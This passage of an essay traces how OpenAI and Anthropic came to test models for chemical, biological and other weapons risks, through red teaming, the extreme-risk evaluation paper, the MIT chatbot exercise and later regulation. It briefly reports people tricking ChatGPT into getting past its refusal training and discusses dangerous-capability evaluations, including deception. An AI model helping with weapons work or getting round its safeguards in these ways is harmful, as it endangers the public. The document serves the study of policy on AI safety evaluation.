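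|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Chemists report that drug-discovery software can propose toxic molecules | Yes | Yes |
| August 2022 | OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts | – | Yes, by example |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Only if the weapons specialists joined late | Yes |
| February 2023 | Gryphon Scientific begins working with AI developers | – | – |
| May 2023 | Researchers call for tests of extreme risks | No | No |
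| June 2023 | A university class reports asking chatbots about pandemics | No | No |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make safety commitments at the White House | No | No |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI | No | No |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit | No | No |

Both exercises began before the second half of 2023, so nothing governments did then could have started them. OpenAI has not said when its weapons specialists joined, but it published their findings in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023. Gryphon had begun its work in February.

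The dates also rule out two warnings from that March. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on 8 March, as Amodei later noted, but OpenAI released GPT-4 only six days afterwards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered the open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, but that letter came out after the release.

Earlier scientific warnings, private contact with officials, the public reaction to ChatGPT and the expectation of regulation all remain possible.

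### A warning from drug discovery

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse its kind of software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, then set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

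They published the result in a scientific journal in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a biological weapons specialist at King's College London, and another colleague. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery.

The main criticism is that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that its suggestions were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She also said that regulation could be premature. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing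 chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many already exist.

The paper is still the best candidate for an outside cause of OpenAI's chemistry testing. It came out five months before the company began recruiting, when people were still discussing it. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) is a podcast interview with two of the paper's authors, released on 26 August 2022. Andrew White's later test, in which GPT-4 used other software to modify a compound and find a supplier, also resembles the paper's experiment.

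But White was a chemical engineer, so it was natural for him to try connecting a new model to the tools of his field. The paper also gives no reason to test whether a model can help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

Urbina's software proposed new molecules to chemists who already knew how to use it. People mostly associate chatbots with a different danger. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to more people. Someone at OpenAI may have read Urbina's paper and wondered what a language model could do, but that would have required a further step.

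Such warnings also predated the paper. Hendrix noted in Tech Policy Press that in December 2020 Lentzos had discussed the possibility of new biological weapons. Because the warnings had been available for so long, they could explain why somebody thought of weapons, but they do much less to explain why the testing began in August 2022, the month OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

The drug-discovery researchers also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so officials heard about AI and chemical weapons from scientists who did not sell chatbots. The magazine does not date the briefing, and nothing in the companies' published accounts suggests that officials then asked them to test for weapons. Anthropic did have a connection with government through Logan Graham, a former adviser, but he could have brought the idea with him without the government requesting it.

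### ChatGPT and the expectation of rules

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers in various fields posted their attempts to make it reveal dangerous information. The results were rarely alarming, according to the Bulletin, but they showed that people could trick the model into doing things its designers had tried to prevent.

This public experiment could have led OpenAI to add weapons specialists to its programme or give them more time. It did not prompt the programme itself, because OpenAI had started recruiting three months earlier.

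The release of ChatGPT is a more plausible influence on Anthropic, since Gryphon began work about three months later. Millions of people were suddenly using a chatbot, and Anthropic was preparing to sell one. But Anthropic had probably chosen Graham before the release, so public attention may only have sped up the biology project.

The companies may also have tested their models because they expected regulation, before any took effect. The European Union had proposed an AI law in 2021, so both knew that rules were likely. But a company preparing for that draft would have had little reason to hire a virologist. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out that the draft concentrated on the risks of using AI in particular settings. They thought a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm even in a setting that seemed safe.

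By July 2023 Anthropic was asking for American rules on weapons testing. That is weak evidence about its reasons six months earlier, and even weaker evidence about OpenAI's reasons in 2022.

### Papers that followed the practice

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, helped to define the field. It counted harm as extreme if it was on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed that developers test both whether a model had dangerous abilities and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully. Its nine examples of dangerous abilities include acquiring weapons, deceiving people and attacking computer systems. It recommended that developers delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough.

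The paper called for more testing of a kind that had already begun. It cites two early examples, the testing of GPT-4's ability to buy chemicals and the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The paper was not purely outside pressure, because ten of its 21 authors worked for Google DeepMind, two for OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, for Anthropic.

The acknowledgements mention an earlier one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, held in February 2023. Jade Leung of OpenAI, who co-wrote the paper, was one of the organisers. Gryphon began its work the same month, though the two may be unconnected. People who worked for AI developers were evidently discussing such tests among themselves before they recommended them in public.

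Shevlane and colleagues also wrote that good evaluations should cover many threats, draw out hidden abilities and be safe to run. Their list does not include a comparison with what people could do without the model, so a developer could have followed this advice closely and still not measured uplift.

The following month, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the danger much more dramatically. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class exercise in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave general guidance on how people obtain them. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as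 scientists credibly identified them.

The exercise could not support such a strong conclusion. It lacked the search-engine group that the blogger 1a3orn had looked for. The students could also search on their own devices while using the chatbots, so nobody can separate what each tool contributed. They had heard experts speak about biological risk beforehand, too. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was "a qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated prompts.

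They also conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They blamed this mainly on limited public knowledge of suitable pathogens, and less on weaknesses in the models. An hour of questions can't settle that, because nobody tried to carry out the advice.

The paper asked for outside specialists to test every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. Anthropic had hired Gryphon months earlier, and OpenAI's experts had already tested GPT-4, which the students used. Still, the exercise was useful evidence that refusal training often didn't stop the chatbots from answering, since they answered most of the students' questions freely.

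### How the companies helped write the commitments

At a meeting in May 2023, President Biden told AI executives that they were responsible for making sure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary commitments.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits AI companies to testing before major releases, both by their own staff and by outsiders, including independent experts in the relevant fields. The companies must pay significant attention to how a model could "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They must also examine cyberattacks, tool use, whether a model could copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.

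OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had covered all of these subjects four months earlier. It also covered nuclear weapons, which the government's list did not mention. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients that many AI companies already did red teaming.

The commitments on testing also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies therefore did not have to repeat the weapons tests on either model or publish more about the tests they had done. The commitments did not require a baseline or set a level of danger that would stop a release. Companies were asked to publish the dangerous capability tests they conducted, but only as far as they could do so responsibly.

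Anthropic wrote that it was "pleased to advocate for and join" the commitments. Amodei told senators that red teaming, on which his company had done early research, had played a prominent role in them. He added that Anthropic had recently briefed American officials and private research institutes on the biology study, and that all had found it "disquieting".

Anthropic did the weapons testing, showed officials the results, supported a promise to do such testing, and then signed it. The promise required little new work from Anthropic, which already had a method and a contractor, but more from any developer that had never tested its models for weapons risks.

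This was not necessarily cynical. Officials could hardly have learned what biological information an unreleased model could provide without the company's help, and a government that wants realistic safety rules will usually ask the people who run the tests. But the companies also influenced what the rules left out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an uplift measurement or a threshold for stopping a release, and the commitments required neither.

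Amodei wanted Congress to go further and require every new model to pass safety tests during training and before release. In his testimony he compared future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed. He proposed that the tests give top priority to national security risks, such as the misuse of biology, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that specialises in measurement, oversee them. He warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said that this might be necessary.

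Senators from both parties repeated the warning about biological attack at the hearing, Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. The companies have kept asking for rules since then. In June 2026, Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* reported that the heads of the three companies had jointly appealed to Congress about AI and biological weapons.

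### Whose interests did the warnings serve?

Critics suspected the warnings were convenient for the companies that gave them. Semafor noted in November 2023 that people repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason to be cautious about open-source models. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to models they kept on their own computers, so restricting open models would have weakened some of their competitors. Amodei had told the Senate that bad actors might repurpose open models if the models became powerful enough.

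Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, raised the objection publicly on 6 December 2023, at the same Senate forum where Casagrande described Gryphon's work. He complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies, so he had a commercial interest in lighter rules, just as Anthropic had a commercial interest in rules it could already meet.

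Alexander Titus, a life scientist who had led biotechnology work at the Department of Defense, objected that AI developers and biosecurity specialists had dominated the discussion, although the resulting policies would also affect medicine, farming and industry (Titus 2023, *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*). He wanted economists, doctors, drug developers and patients to take part. He argued that restrictions based on an exaggerated risk could also cause deaths by delaying treatments.

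Titus had asked the teams testing models for biological risks how much of the same knowledge was already on the internet, and he knew of no one who had made the comparison. RAND had made it but had not yet published the results. As Titus said, lawmakers had been debating the danger for months without those results.

Critics have also accused philanthropic funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, of steering the debate towards biological risk. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, supported work on both AI safety and pandemics. This shared funding may help explain how specialists in the two subjects came to know each other and why they often gave policymakers the same advice. It does not show that a funder chose what OpenAI or Anthropic tested. A grant for the testing itself would be better evidence, but neither company's account of its project mentions one.

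Biosecurity specialists had been worrying about the spread of dangerous biology long before chatbots, which is a good reply to the claim that funders or AI companies created their concern. Soice and colleagues, for instance, trace the case for screening orders of synthetic DNA back to 2006. Titus also supported better screening, so the two sides agreed on at least one precaution that does not depend on how much a chatbot helps. Casagrande was glad that the companies were taking the subject seriously.

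Some specialists also wanted more than voluntary promises. Inglesby, who leads the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that developers should have to red-team models with serious potential for misuse. He wanted a government agency to audit the models and tell Congress what powers it needed to act if one failed. These rules would apply to the companies that had warned of the risks as well as to their competitors.

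Experts in the field disagreed, however. Michael Montague, a scholar at Inglesby's own centre, told Semafor that even if an attacker managed to make a pathogen, nobody could predict how it would behave in a human population once released. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who warned about biological weapons rarely discussed such practical obstacles. This supports the complaint that policymakers heard a one-sided case. But company lobbying and philanthropic money in Washington in 2023 can't explain why OpenAI started testing in 2022.

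### Spreading the tests and making them compulsory

OpenAI linked one later weapons test to the White House commitments. In a statement for the British summit, it wrote that it had tested DALL-E 3, its new image generator, for visual information that could help someone develop, acquire or disperse weapons of mass destruction. It described this test as falling "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". The commitments may well have prompted this test, since the outside testers of DALL-E 2 had concentrated on other subjects and an image generator is a less obvious source of help with a weapon than a chatbot.

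Google also signed the commitments before its Gemini report mentioned tests for potential biohazards. But by then Google could have read about OpenAI's and Anthropic's work, so the tests can't be credited entirely to the government.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) extended the list to 15 companies on 12 September. However, the new text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), called for attention to weapons only "where relevant" to what a model could do and how people would use it. This was sensible for a company with a narrow product, but it let each company decide whether weapons were relevant.

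The executive order of 30 October gave the government a stronger role. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, and directed federal agencies to develop safeguards against using AI to make dangerous biological materials. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

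Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the November summit, which gave the government its own specialists who could test models. At a later summit, in May 2024, 26 countries agreed to work together on risk thresholds for AI that could help create biological weapons, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. OpenAI has since worked with British and American government institutes, including on tests of its safeguards against biological misuse and evaluations of its models' abilities in chemistry and biology. Amodei had suggested in 2023 that governments and other third parties should lead such work.

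The law now also addresses weapons risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The act and the code both date from 2025, three years after OpenAI began recruiting its experts.

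The most important thing outside pressure has achieved is to make testing for weapons risks compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic began this testing before any government publicly asked them to, and other developers could have copied them without government help. But without a legal requirement, a company can drop its tests or rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its promise to pause.
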